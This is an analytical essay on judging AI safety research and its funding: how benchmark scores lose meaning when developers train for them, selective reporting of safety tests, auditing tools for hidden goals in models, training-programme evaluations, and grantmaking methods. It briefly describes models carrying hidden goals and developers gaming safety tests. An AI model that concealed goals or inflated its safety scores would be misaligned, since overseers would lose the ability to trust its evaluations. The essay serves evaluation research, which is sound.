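Suppose that before anyone cares about the test, real safety has a variance of 4 and test skill has a variance of 1. A model that scores 10 points above average is then about 8 points safer than average. Now suppose customers and regulators start rewarding high scores, and some developers train hard for the test while others don't. If the variance of test skill rises to 16, the same 10-point lead represents only 2 points of real safety, but someone relying on the old data would still expect 8. This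 violates the surrogate index's comparability assumption, because the old relationship between scores and safety no longer holds.

How much harm comes from rewarding test results depends on the test. If the easiest way to pass is to make the model safer, rewards can do a lot of good. Using several measures also helps, because a trick that raises one may not raise the others. For example, a misleading advertisement can get more clicks, but the people who click don't stay long on the website.

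Developers can also choose which scores to publish. BBQ, a test of bias, includes questions whose correct answer is clear from the context, as a contrast to the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Ren and colleagues found that results on the clear questions mostly tracked capability, and they complain that Google DeepMind presented such results as evidence of safety. This can happen without cheating, since a company that runs 20 tests will naturally want to talk about the ones that went well.

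### Building a surrogate that can fail

A researcher can make a surrogate more informative by writing down how it is supposed to lead to the final benefit. For example, a tool for finding hidden goals in AI models has to find goals that researchers planted, then goals that arose by accident. Developers then have to use it before release, and delay or retrain a model when it finds something. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A high success rate on planted goals is evidence only for the first step, and a funder who can see all the steps is less likely to mistake it for evidence of the final benefit.

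The researcher should also say in advance what result would count as failure. For example, the tool might fail if it does no better than ordinary conversation on the models that are hardest to investigate. Most of the extra tools in the AuditBench experiments failed in this way. A good result should raise confidence only slightly if no plausible result would have lowered it. Citations are weak evidence for this reason, because almost any paper that gets attention will collect some.

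Withheld tests help too, but each one becomes less informative once researchers use it to choose between methods, as happened in Anthropic's 2026 experiments. An outside group could keep a supply of unseen tests and decide when to use them. The developer would then be less able to train for the tests and couldn't leave out unfavorable results.

The doctors who ran CAST could also check the last step, whether a steadier heartbeat improved survival, because enough patients died within ten months to tell. Alignment researchers can't yet check that step because it involves systems nobody has built. If a tool fails at an earlier step, it probably won't help, and funders can act on that now. But even a tool that passes every available test might miss a hidden goal in a much more capable model, and evidence of that could come only from the model itself.

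## Comparison groups for training programmes

The number of people who go on to work in AI safety is another surrogate outcome, but researchers can at least compare it between the applicants a training programme admits and the many it rejects. A programme has probably achieved very little if all its graduates would have joined the field at the same time and done the same work without it.

### What the programmes publish

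By 2026, funders had put at least $70 million into training people for AI safety. That year, an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 of these programmes. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort started. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats beside their main figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

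If a training programme doesn't report its survey's response rate, readers can't tell how far the result might be from the true figure for all alumni. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about 12 weeks, is one of the more open programmes. When it surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 72 people, or 46 percent, replied, and 78 percent of those who replied were doing alignment work. The share among all early alumni could therefore have been anywhere from 36 percent, if none of those who didn't reply were doing alignment work, to 90 percent, if all of them were. MATS now puts the share of its alumni working in AI safety at about 80 percent.

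Richer programmes didn't publish better evidence. BlueDot Impact had raised $35 million and advertised that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define these roles or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. A member of MATS's staff suggested that the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money. Programmes with willing donors had less reason to commission and publish an assessment, and MATS's largest funder had reviewed MATS privately.

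ML4Good, a training programme that wasn't among the 17, soon responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment. It said it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Two ways a placement can add nothing

A graduate who gets a job in AI safety adds to the field only if that person wouldn't have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the job. In numbers:

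researchers added = graduates × (placement rate with the programme − rate without it) × share of extra placements that displace nobody equally good

Suppose 60 of a programme's 100 graduates find safety jobs, and 45 would have done so without it. If equally good people would have taken 10 of the other 15 jobs, the programme has added five researchers, although it can accurately report 60 placements.

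Programmes usually estimate what the rate would have been without them by asking graduates. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the fellowship. MATS reported those two answers together, although they mean different things. In answers that overlapped with these, 10 percent said that the fellowship had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. But 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without any stipend, and the auditor suspects that people this keen would mostly have found their way into the field, though some may still have needed a mentor. Fellows could only guess what they might have done instead in the winter of 2023–24, but when MATS asked, 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21 percent mentioned a job at a technology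 company outside alignment.

None of the 17 programmes had published anything about who else would have filled the jobs. Junior researchers seem fairly easy to replace. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise newcomers. If that is right, another good junior candidate may change who gets a job without changing how many people the field can employ.

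The auditor suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. Their answers would also be guesses, but the managers have at least seen the other candidates.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

To test whether people would have entered the field anyway, the auditor proposes that researchers compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, using scores the programmes already hold.

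The programme would first choose an outcome and publish it with the planned analysis before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, it could run the comparison privately and release it only if the result was flattering. The auditor suggests measuring whether applicants are working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome.

The programme would then share its applicants' scores and the cutoff. It would need their consent or another legal basis, since they gave their details for a different purpose. Someone who didn't know who had been accepted would look up all the applicants' jobs and papers. These are mostly public, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected applicants answering a survey.

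Finally, the researchers would fit a line to the outcomes on each side and measure the jump between them:

effect at the cutoff = predicted placement rate just above − predicted placement rate just below

Suppose the rate is 60 percent just above the cutoff and 45 percent just below it, and rises by 2 percentage points per point of score on both sides. Comparing everyone within five points of the cutoff would give average rates of 65 and 40 percent, a gap of 25 percentage points. Ten of those percentage points come from the admitted applicants' higher scores. The two fitted lines remove this part and leave the jump of 15 at the cutoff.

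The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. It would fail if staff raised the scores of favourites to get them admitted, so researchers should check that people on both sides of the cutoff had similar records beforehand. A fixed standard works as well as an arbitrary cutoff, as long as the last person admitted resembles the first person rejected. ML4Good objected that it sometimes admits everyone who meets a fixed standard, but its own staff think that applicants just above and just below the standard are similar.

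Other evidence suggests that small differences in score mean little. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues that it is very hard to tell who will become a great safety researcher. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Those ratings cover only people who got in, which makes applications look less informative than they would across all applicants.

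### Early-career grants in the Netherlands

Sociologists have already used this design to study Dutch competitions for a €250,000 grant, open to researchers who had recently finished a doctorate (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018, *The Matthew effect in science funding*). Reviewers ranked the applicants, and everyone above the funding line got a grant. The sociologists compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers and followed their careers for years.

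| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the main mid-career grant | 40 percent | 59 percent |
| Won that grant | 10 percent | 26 percent |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19 percent | 28 percent |

After eight years the narrow winners had also collected about €180,000 more in other grants than the narrow losers. Bol and colleagues found no comparable jump in mid-career success between neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list, so the winners' advantage probably didn't come from being slightly better researchers.

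Much of the gap in mid-career grants arose because people who lost the early grant competition applied less often than winners. If they had applied as often and kept their own success rate of one in four, about 15 percent of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10 percent. Winning the early grant changed people's careers, but it produced no detectable jump in their publications or citations.

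A near-miss study of a fellowship might likewise find a large effect on hiring even if the training taught little, because employers treat admission as a sign of quality. This is a good reason to measure the quality of applicants' research as well as their jobs. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their CVs, though MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

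The size of the Dutch effect may not hold elsewhere. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a replication by the Research on Research Institute, which covered more than 100,000 applications to six funders. Early winners were again more likely to win later, mainly because they applied more often. Across all applicants, 26 percent of early winners and 15 percent of early losers won later funding. Among those close to the funding cutoff, the figures were about 20 and 18 percent, a gap that chance might explain. A training programme could exaggerate its effect just as badly if it compared its graduates with everyone it had rejected.

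In the replication, near-miss losers who applied again also had better citation records than winners who applied again. RoRI thinks this is more likely because losers tended to reapply only if their research was going well than because failure had made them stronger. A follow-up of rejected applicants could easily have the same bias if it compared fellows only with those who stayed in AI safety, because the ones who gave up would be missing.

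### How many people a study needs

Few training programmes are large enough to study alone. In a group of 36 fellows who stayed on after the main MATS programme in 2024, MATS found 61 percent working full-time on AI safety within five months. Nobody knows the rate for similar people who were turned away. Suppose it is 45 percent and the programme raises it to 60. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial with random admission needs roughly:

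people per group = 7.85 × [0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40] / 0.15² ≈ 170

A near-miss study needs several times as many people as a randomised trial. Admitted applicants all have higher scores than rejected ones, and separating the effect of admission from the effect of the score reduces precision. The required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between score and admission. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, r² is 0.75 and the study needs four times as many people, or about 680 per group.

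LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, while MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026. Even with 120 fellows and 120 applicants who narrowly missed a place, a study could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 33 percentage points, compared with 18 points if the programme had assigned places by lottery.

Researchers could get a larger sample by measuring every applicant's distance from their own programme's cutoff and analysing all the programmes together. If a third of Żurek's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows were close enough to a cutoff to be useful, one year would supply 670 to 830. That is about enough, but only if nearly every programme took part. The result would also be an average across programmes, so it wouldn't show which ones worked.

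Some programmes also have no single score at which the chance of admission jumps. MATS, for example, scored about 2,200 applicants in 2026 and sent roughly the best 600 to its mentors, who ranked the ones they wanted. According to MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, among applicants at that stage, offers went to 38 percent of the top tenth by score, 2 percent of the fourth-lowest tenth and 19 percent of the bottom tenth.

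Researchers could use the earlier cutoff, which decides which applicants reach the mentors, but passing it gives applicants only a chance of a place. If that chance is 19 percent, a programme that raises placement by 15 percentage points would produce a gap of only about 3 points at the cutoff. Detecting that gap would take nearly 28 times as many people as it would if everyone who passed got a place. A better option is to follow Bol and colleagues and use the mentors' rankings to compare the last people who got offers with the first on the waiting list. MATS put only 63 people on its waiting list in 2026, so this would need many rounds.

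Some rejected applicants also get training later, from the same programme or a similar one. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 percent of the 2026 applicants had applied before. In a separate collection of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, about one fellow in five had done at least one other. If a fifth of the near misses later got the same benefit, the 15-point effect would appear to be 12 points, and even a lottery would need about 270 people per group to detect it.

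A small study could do harm if people misread it. With 60 people per group and random admission, a measured gain of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so it wouldn't be statistically significant. A careless funder might then conclude that the programme didn't work.

### Replies from the programmes

MATS's main objection is that its mentors effectively choose the fellows. The mentors are volunteers, good mentors are scarcer than good applicants, and they want to work only with the people they pick. This is a serious objection to admitting people at random, but not to a near-miss study of past cohorts, which wouldn't change who gets in or take up any mentor's time.

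MATS also says its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers quickly, including people who would have got there eventually. Its staff think AI may match human abilities generally within only a few years, and that 6 to 18 months is a long time to wait for results. The auditor answers that researchers can compare how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first safety job, and that most of the wait is already over for past cohorts.

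A study that ignored timing could badly misjudge a programme that helps people enter the field sooner. Suppose a fellowship gets all its fellows into the field after 12 months instead of 24. A researcher who checked at 18 months would credit the fellowship with every fellow's job, while one who checked at 30 months would find no effect. The benefit is an extra year of work from each fellow, so time to first job is a better main outcome than employment on a single date.

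Staff at ML4Good say they run their course largely for the best three of about 15 participants, who they think often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study can't directly measure the course's effect on those three, because nobody like them was rejected. The auditor replies that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to people near the cutoff.

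One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". If that is right, the programme may have achieved more by training one fellow than by training dozens who were barely admitted. Even a trial that admitted the strongest applicants at random might not show how much the programme helps, since the result could depend on whether a future founder happened to be admitted or turned away.

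The auditor accepts that a near-miss study measures the programme's effect only on applicants near the cutoff. That estimate is useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60. A funder deciding whether the programme should exist also needs to know how it affects its strongest fellows.

Comparing fellows with near misses can also overstate a programme's effect, even in large samples. If the number of jobs is fixed, fellows may take jobs that near misses would otherwise have got. Suppose 45 people in each group of 100 would have found work without the programme, and the programme shifts seven of those jobs from near misses to fellows. The rates become 52 and 38 percent, an apparent gain of 14 points, although the total number of people who found work hasn't changed. Comparing subsidized regions with the neighbours they draw factories from overstates the gain in the same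 way. Programmes would need evidence from employers to rule out such a shift in jobs.

### Admission and funding by lottery

A lottery removes the need to separate the effect of admission from the effect of an applicant's score, and some research funders already use one. In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among applications that had passed peer review. A study involving HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers and received 1.06 times as many citations. The plausible range for the papers ratio was 0.67 to 1.39, so funding might have cut output by up to a third or raised it by up to 39%.

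An earlier paper, *The effect of public funding on research output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2018), examined a different New Zealand fund. Without a lottery, it used reviewers' rankings to adjust for differences between winners and losers, and found that funding was associated with 6 to 15 percent more publications. This estimate is well within the trial's range, but the trial was too small to show whether the estimate was right.

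Larger trials would take many years. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) calculated the size and length of a trial to test whether a lottery picks better medical research than a panel does. Detecting a moderate effect would require 264 funded projects and therefore 1,320 applications, which one large funder would take 7.3 years to collect. Final results on patients would arrive in about year 17. Stafford and colleagues recommend that funders run such trials together and consider outcomes they can measure sooner. The British Academy has used a lottery for its small grants since 2022 and is working with independent academics to analyse the results, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*.

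A lottery can also change what gets funded. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme draws lots among risky proposals that a jury has already approved. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports that success there depended less on applicants' past citations than in the fund's ordinary scheme, and that citations to the funded projects varied more. The lottery may not have caused that variation, because the programme also hides applicants' names at first and asks for ideas that might fail. About a quarter of the winners said their projects had missed their original aims.

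A fellowship could limit its lottery to candidates near the admission cutoff. With 120 places, it might admit its 60 strongest applicants outright and choose the other 60 by lot from the next 120. Each round would add 60 people to the admitted group and 60 to the comparison group, so three rounds would reach the 170 per group needed to detect a rise from 45 to 60 percent. Mentors could each name two people they would be happy to supervise, and the fellowship could pick one at random. Mentors would sometimes lose their first choice, which would matter only to the extent that their rankings are accurate.

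Participants in the discussion of the audit disagreed about whether choosing among qualified applicants by lottery would be fair to a strong applicant who lost, though the usual argument for sharing scarce help by lottery also applies here. One participant suggested giving the losers a certificate saying that they had qualified. If employers valued the certificate as much as admission, any remaining difference between winners and losers would come from the fellowship rather than the prestige of being chosen.

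## How funders decide without a trial

Most alignment funders have no trial results to consult and no plans to run a trial, but they still have to choose between, say, a laboratory that needs computing power and a campaign group that wants to brief politicians. Some try to calculate which would do more good. Others spread their money across many risky projects, use forecasts or rely on the judgement of people who know the field.

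### Counting in microdooms

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million cut in the total chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A project that lowered the chance from 10 percent to 9.99 percent would avert 100 microdooms. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, once suggested comparing projects by the microdooms they avert per dollar, since the unit works for both research and political campaigns. People with very different estimates of how many people will ever live can also use the unit, because they can still agree on how much a project changes the odds.

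One published estimate puts the value of an additional career in AI safety at 49 microdooms. It fits a field of 350 people, in which each newcomer adds less than the one before, and an ideal workforce of 100,000 that would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. This formula reproduces the result:

risk removed by n people = 0.20 × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001)

Going from 350 to 351 people reduces the risk by another 0.0000494, or about 49 microdooms. With 8 billion people alive, one microdoom is equivalent to 8,000 lives. GiveWell's top charities save a life for about $5,000. At that price, a microdoom is worth $40 million, and one more career is worth nearly $2 billion.

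The estimate that the next person would avert about 49 microdooms comes mostly from the shape of the curve. By the same formula, the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, and the first person alone lowered it by 1.2 points. Nobody has evidence for either figure. If the field already had 3,500 people, the next one would avert only about 5 microdooms.

In another model from the same exercise, the risk falls linearly by 10 points as the workforce grows from 350 to 10,000, so each extra person averts about 10 microdooms. In the third, the current 350 people are assumed to be lowering the risk by 10 points already, with a tenth of them doing 90 percent of the good. The average is then 286 microdooms a person, but the median is 31. This model divides the credit for what the field is assumed to have achieved, so it doesn't measure what a newcomer would add.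 None of the three models includes people whose work increases the risk, so the estimates can never be negative.

An estimate in microdooms also doesn't show how long the estimator expects the danger to last, and people disagree about this. Suppose a project removes 0.1 percentage points of this year's risk. If the danger ends this year, the project averts 1,000 microdooms. If the world then faces a 5 percent risk in each of the next 99 years, it has a 0.6 percent chance of getting through them, so the project averts about 6.

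The fund manager who had suggested microdooms per dollar later decided that correct estimates were too difficult, and that grantmakers mostly have to make qualitative best guesses.

### Marking down a rough estimate

A funder who reads that one career is worth $2 billion will probably be suspicious, but needs some way to decide how much to discount the figure. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed one in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

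Estimates of a project's value don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky weights them by their precision instead. The funder begins with a prior, which is the value to expect from this kind of project before seeing the estimate. Then:

adjusted value = (prior / s₀² + estimate / s²) / (1 / s₀² + 1 / s²)

Here s₀ is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the standard error of the estimate. Meager used the same kind of weighting to move noisy microcredit results towards the average. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

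Suppose projects of a certain kind are worth 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new one is worth 100. The table shows how the adjusted value depends on the estimate's standard error.

| Standard error of the estimate | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 percent | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10 percent | 10.9 |
| 1 | 50 percent | 50.5 |
| 0.3 | 92 percent | 91.8 |

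An estimate of 100 with a standard error of 30 barely changes the answer, though that error may seem modest. People often allow for doubt by multiplying an estimate by the chance that it is right. Even a 10 percent chance would give a value of 10, nine times the adjusted figure.

Karnofsky also used the formula against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless given a few dollars. However unlikely the threat is, a large enough harm seems to justify paying. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the claimed value X is so rough that its standard error is also X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the larger claim counts for less.

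These results depend on a prior shaped like a bell curve, which makes a true value of 100 practically impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Karnofsky, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but objected that the right prior isn't always normal or log-normal. Suppose instead that 99 projects in 100 follow the original prior, while one in 100 comes from an exceptional group whose values also average 1 but have a standard deviation of 100. An estimate of 100 with a standard error of 30 then raises the chance that the project is exceptional from 1 percent to about 30 percent, and the adjusted value is 28 instead of 1.1. If only one project in 1,000 is exceptional, the adjusted value is 4.8.

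Global health charities can get some idea of this spread by comparing programmes that researchers have measured. An alignment funder has no list of past projects with known values, so it can't tell whether one in 100 or one in 1,000 is exceptional. The two assumptions lead to answers that differ about sixfold. The adjustment is still good protection against taking a rough figure literally, but the funder can't use it to find the right figure.

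Karnofsky didn't want funders to rely on the formula either. He thought that writing down a prior often loses information that an experienced person uses but can't state, though he admitted that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants. He gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of reasoning, because such lines are less likely to share the same errors.

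### How assumptions decide an allocation

Estimates can also guide how to divide a budget. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulated AI company should take the computing power for extra safety research from its customers or from the research that makes its models more capable. Gan uses the same model of the company as in the study of risk ceilings, in which safety research steadily reduces the danger from more capable systems.

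The company starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. The regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent.

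These two results are closer than they look. In the model, the chance of catastrophe depends on the accumulated danger, H:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

When the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, H drops from 1.39 to 0.71, and when it falls from 25 to 14 percent, H drops from 0.29 to 0.15. Safety research cuts H by almost half in both cases because Gan assumes it is that productive. The plan averts more microdooms in the first case, 240,000 compared with 110,000, only because the starting risk is higher.

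Whether to take computing power from customers or from capability research depends not on the starting risk but on how much customers gain once that research is finished and the company can use its computing power for something else. If customers would get more than 63.5 percent of the total after that, any delay loses them a lot, and taking computing power from them now causes a smaller loss than slowing the research. If they would get less, slowing the research causes the smaller loss. The same is true if capability research already takes more than 64 percent of the company's computing power. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of computing spending went to something other than paying customers.

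Gan presents the figures as a scenario built on judgments about risk, not as estimates of the real chance of catastrophe. Someone who accepts the assumptions can learn which to investigate first. In this model, a company's accounts are enough to change who should pay, and they are much easier to check than the productivity of safety research.

### Judging a whole portfolio

A funder who can't trust the estimate for any one grant may still do well across many. Open Philanthropy called this hits-based giving in 2016. It said it was open to work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, and it suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the good.

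Suppose each $1 million grant has a 5 percent chance of producing $50 million in benefits and otherwise produces nothing. The average return is $2.50 per dollar. A funder who makes ten such grants will have no successes about 60 percent of the time, and will look just like a funder who chooses badly. With 100 grants, the chance of no successes is below 1 percent, so a large funder should be able to find out whether its approach works if it can recognise a success. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 for someone to do it.

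Development economists have made such a count for a fund inside USAID, the American government's aid agency. Development Innovation Ventures, or DIV, supported 41 innovations between 2010 and 2012, and most of them never reached many people. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, explains how he and three colleagues nevertheless put a minimum on the return from the whole portfolio:

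minimum return = benefits credited to the fund from its measured successes / cost of the whole portfolio

According to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, nine of the innovations reached more than a million people, and five of them had data good enough to estimate their value. For each of the five, the economists multiplied the number of people reached by the net benefit per person. They then credited DIV with a share of the total equal to its share of the money spent developing the innovation.

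One of the five was a programme that distributed reading glasses. A trial had found that glasses raised the productivity of tea pickers by 22 percent. The economists cautiously assumed half that gain for the 6.8 million pairs distributed. DIV had supplied $430,000, or 5 percent of the development money, so the economists credited it with 5 percent of the benefits, or $31.8 million. DIV's share of the benefits from all five innovations came to $281 million by 2019. The entire portfolio had cost $16 million, including administration, so each dollar returned at least $17 in benefits.

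The economists didn't need to know what the other 36 innovations had achieved, as long as they hadn't done great harm. Those innovations would have had to do about $265 million of damage to bring the return down to one dollar per dollar spent, which is hard to imagine for projects such as a handwashing device or savings accounts for schoolchildren.

Kremer points out that the method doesn't measure what would have happened without the fund. In a Gulf Times article, Duflo and Kremer argue that DIV's investments were additional because private companies wouldn't have made them. But charities or other governments might have. Even so, the fund would have covered its costs if only about 6 percent of the credited benefits depended on it. Kremer discloses that he has an interest in the result, because he was DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations.

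The method can give very different answers when the credit is harder to divide. The Global Innovation Fund's *Social Rate of Return* (2023) reports at least $5 in benefits per dollar for a portfolio of 38 innovations. Well over half of the credited benefits came from a single radio campaign to encourage family planning. The fund took credit for 65 percent of that campaign's benefits, but for only 10 percent of the benefits of One Acre Fund, which serves small farmers. If it had also taken credit for only 10 percent of the campaign's benefits, its total credit would have fallen by half. The fund acknowledges that there is no single correct way to allocate credit.

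DIV was part of USAID until the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that DIV relaunched in February 2026 as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two private donors. According to the DIV Fund's *One of America’s best foreign aid programs is back from the dead* (2026), $45 million of this came from Coefficient Giving. On its website, the DIV Fund now puts its return at $39 per dollar, which it describes as an updated estimate.

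Coefficient Giving could not calculate a similar minimum for its alignment grants. It knows what the grants cost, but nobody has measured the benefit of even one success. The economists could value the glasses because they had a count of the pairs and a trial that measured the effect of a pair. An alignment funder can count the people who use models trained with human feedback, but it doesn't know how much safer the method has made those models, and Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether the early work did more good than harm. The funder also can't assume that its failed grants were harmless. A single grant that sped up the arrival of dangerous AI could outweigh everything the successful ones achieved.

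### Forecasts with and without a grant

A donor can ask a forecaster to predict how a project would turn out with and without a grant, even though the donor can observe only one of those outcomes. FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, did this in 2026 for 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July. The tool forecast each project's chance of success if the donor gave nothing, part of the sum requested or all of it. The forecast for no grant accounts for the chance that other donors step in. Comparing each project with itself avoids the selection bias of comparing funded projects with rejected ones.

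FutureSearch defined success as uptake. A project would succeed if, by the end of 2028, a named outsider had taken a publicly documented action that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work. The company adapted this definition to each proposal, as in these two cases.

| Project | Outcome by the end of 2028 | No grant | Partial grant | Full grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, a campaign group | 250 members of parliament from G7 countries other than the US listed on its campaign statements | 39 percent | 54 percent ($250,000) | 70 percent ($1 million) |
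| Timaeus, an alignment research group | Two unaffiliated safety organisations or researchers use or extend its methods | 46 percent | 47 percent ($150,000) | 49 percent ($589,000) |

The forecasts suggest that ControlAI would make good use of a grant and that Timaeus would do nearly as well without one. They also help funders decide how much to give. The first $250,000 for ControlAI adds 15 percentage points, at about $17,000 per point, while the remaining $750,000 adds 16, at about $47,000 per point.

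But uptake is only a surrogate, like adoption, and a politician's signature may do much more or much less good than the use of a research method. In a formula:

value of a grant = increase in the chance of uptake × benefit if uptake happens

FutureSearch forecast only the first part. Per dollar, the ControlAI grant raises the chance of uptake about six times as much as the Timaeus grant. If uptake of Timaeus's methods would do more than six times as much good as the signatures, Timaeus is the better choice. The company acknowledges that uptake isn't the same as impact, and it left out projects that didn't suit the question. It also warns that its tool may overlook red flags that hardly affect the chance of uptake but would matter to a donor.

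The company has a commercial interest in persuading donors that such forecasts are useful, and nobody can check these until the end of 2028. Even then, no single result can confirm the difference a grant made. The total across all 18 projects doesn't help much either. The forecasts imply about 5.9 successes if the donor funds none of them and about 8.5 if the donor funds them all, but chance alone would typically move the total by about two if the projects succeed or fail independently. The forecaster would need a record over several hundred proposals, preferably with some grants awarded by lottery, before a donor could put much trust in the predicted differences.

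### Reviewers, recommenders and payment afterwards

The people who run alignment funds decide most grants by judgement. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may also score it. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, which was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9.

Averaging scores favors projects that all the reviewers like. Three scores of 3 would get a project funded, while two scores of 5 and one of −2 would average 2.7 and fall short of the later threshold. This is a problem for a funder looking for hits, because one reviewer may think a brilliant idea is foolish. But averaging also gives weight to a reviewer who thinks a project is dangerous, which may be true of some alignment research.

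The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on a group of recommenders. It passes their anonymous comments on to applicants and allows one round of follow-up questions. Several people's judgments should be more accurate than one person's, but only if their errors differ. Suppose each recommender's estimate is typically off by 10 points. If five recommenders' errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because the recommenders all consult the same friends, the average is off by about 8.2. Correlated errors are a real possibility in such a small field. One recommender, judging a political group in Washington, admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

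Funders could also pay for work after it is done, when people know more about its value. In an impact market, investors pay for a project at the start, and a funder later buys the credit from them if the work turned out well. An investor might put $100,000 into a project that has a 20 percent chance of earning $600,000 from the funder. The investor would get back $120,000 on average, and the funder wouldn't pay for failures. Supporters also hope early investments would draw attention to good researchers whose work the main funders don't yet understand.

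This works well if the funder can recognise success afterwards. In a discussion of impact markets, one safety researcher objected that a funder of alignment work may know only slightly more than the investor did. The prices would then look reasonable because two uninformed guesses agreed. The researcher also expected that the most important work would be the hardest to explain to a buyer, and that a large impact market would therefore draw people towards more ordinary projects.

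Retroactive payment can also encourage harmful projects. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $2 million of harm. On average it does $500,000 of harm. But if the funder pays $1 million for the good result and nothing for the bad one, an investor can expect to receive $500,000 and will back the project if it costs less than that. The funder can prevent this by refusing to reward projects that were bad bets at the start, but then it has to make the judgement about risks that it was trying to postpone.

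### Green-Lowe's case for written criteria

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that stopped operating in 2025 after the main AI safety funders declined to support it. The funders' explanations contained no scores. Open Philanthropy wrote that the group's counterfactual impact didn't clear its "especially high bar" for political advocacy and that it had doubts about the group's political skills. Longview Philanthropy wrote only that it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund.

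Green-Lowe spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the qualities that could not be counted. Green-Lowe found almost no one at the AI safety funds who had made grants outside effective altruism, the movement that most of these funds come from. He suspects that grantmakers favour research over advocacy because many of them used to be researchers, and that written criteria would force them to notice this preference.

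Open Philanthropy published criteria, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but said it applied them "holistically". Green-Lowe wants funders to put a number on each criterion and explain any decision that departs from the total. He estimates that a funder giving away more than $100 million a year could do this for about $600,000, roughly half a percent of its grants.

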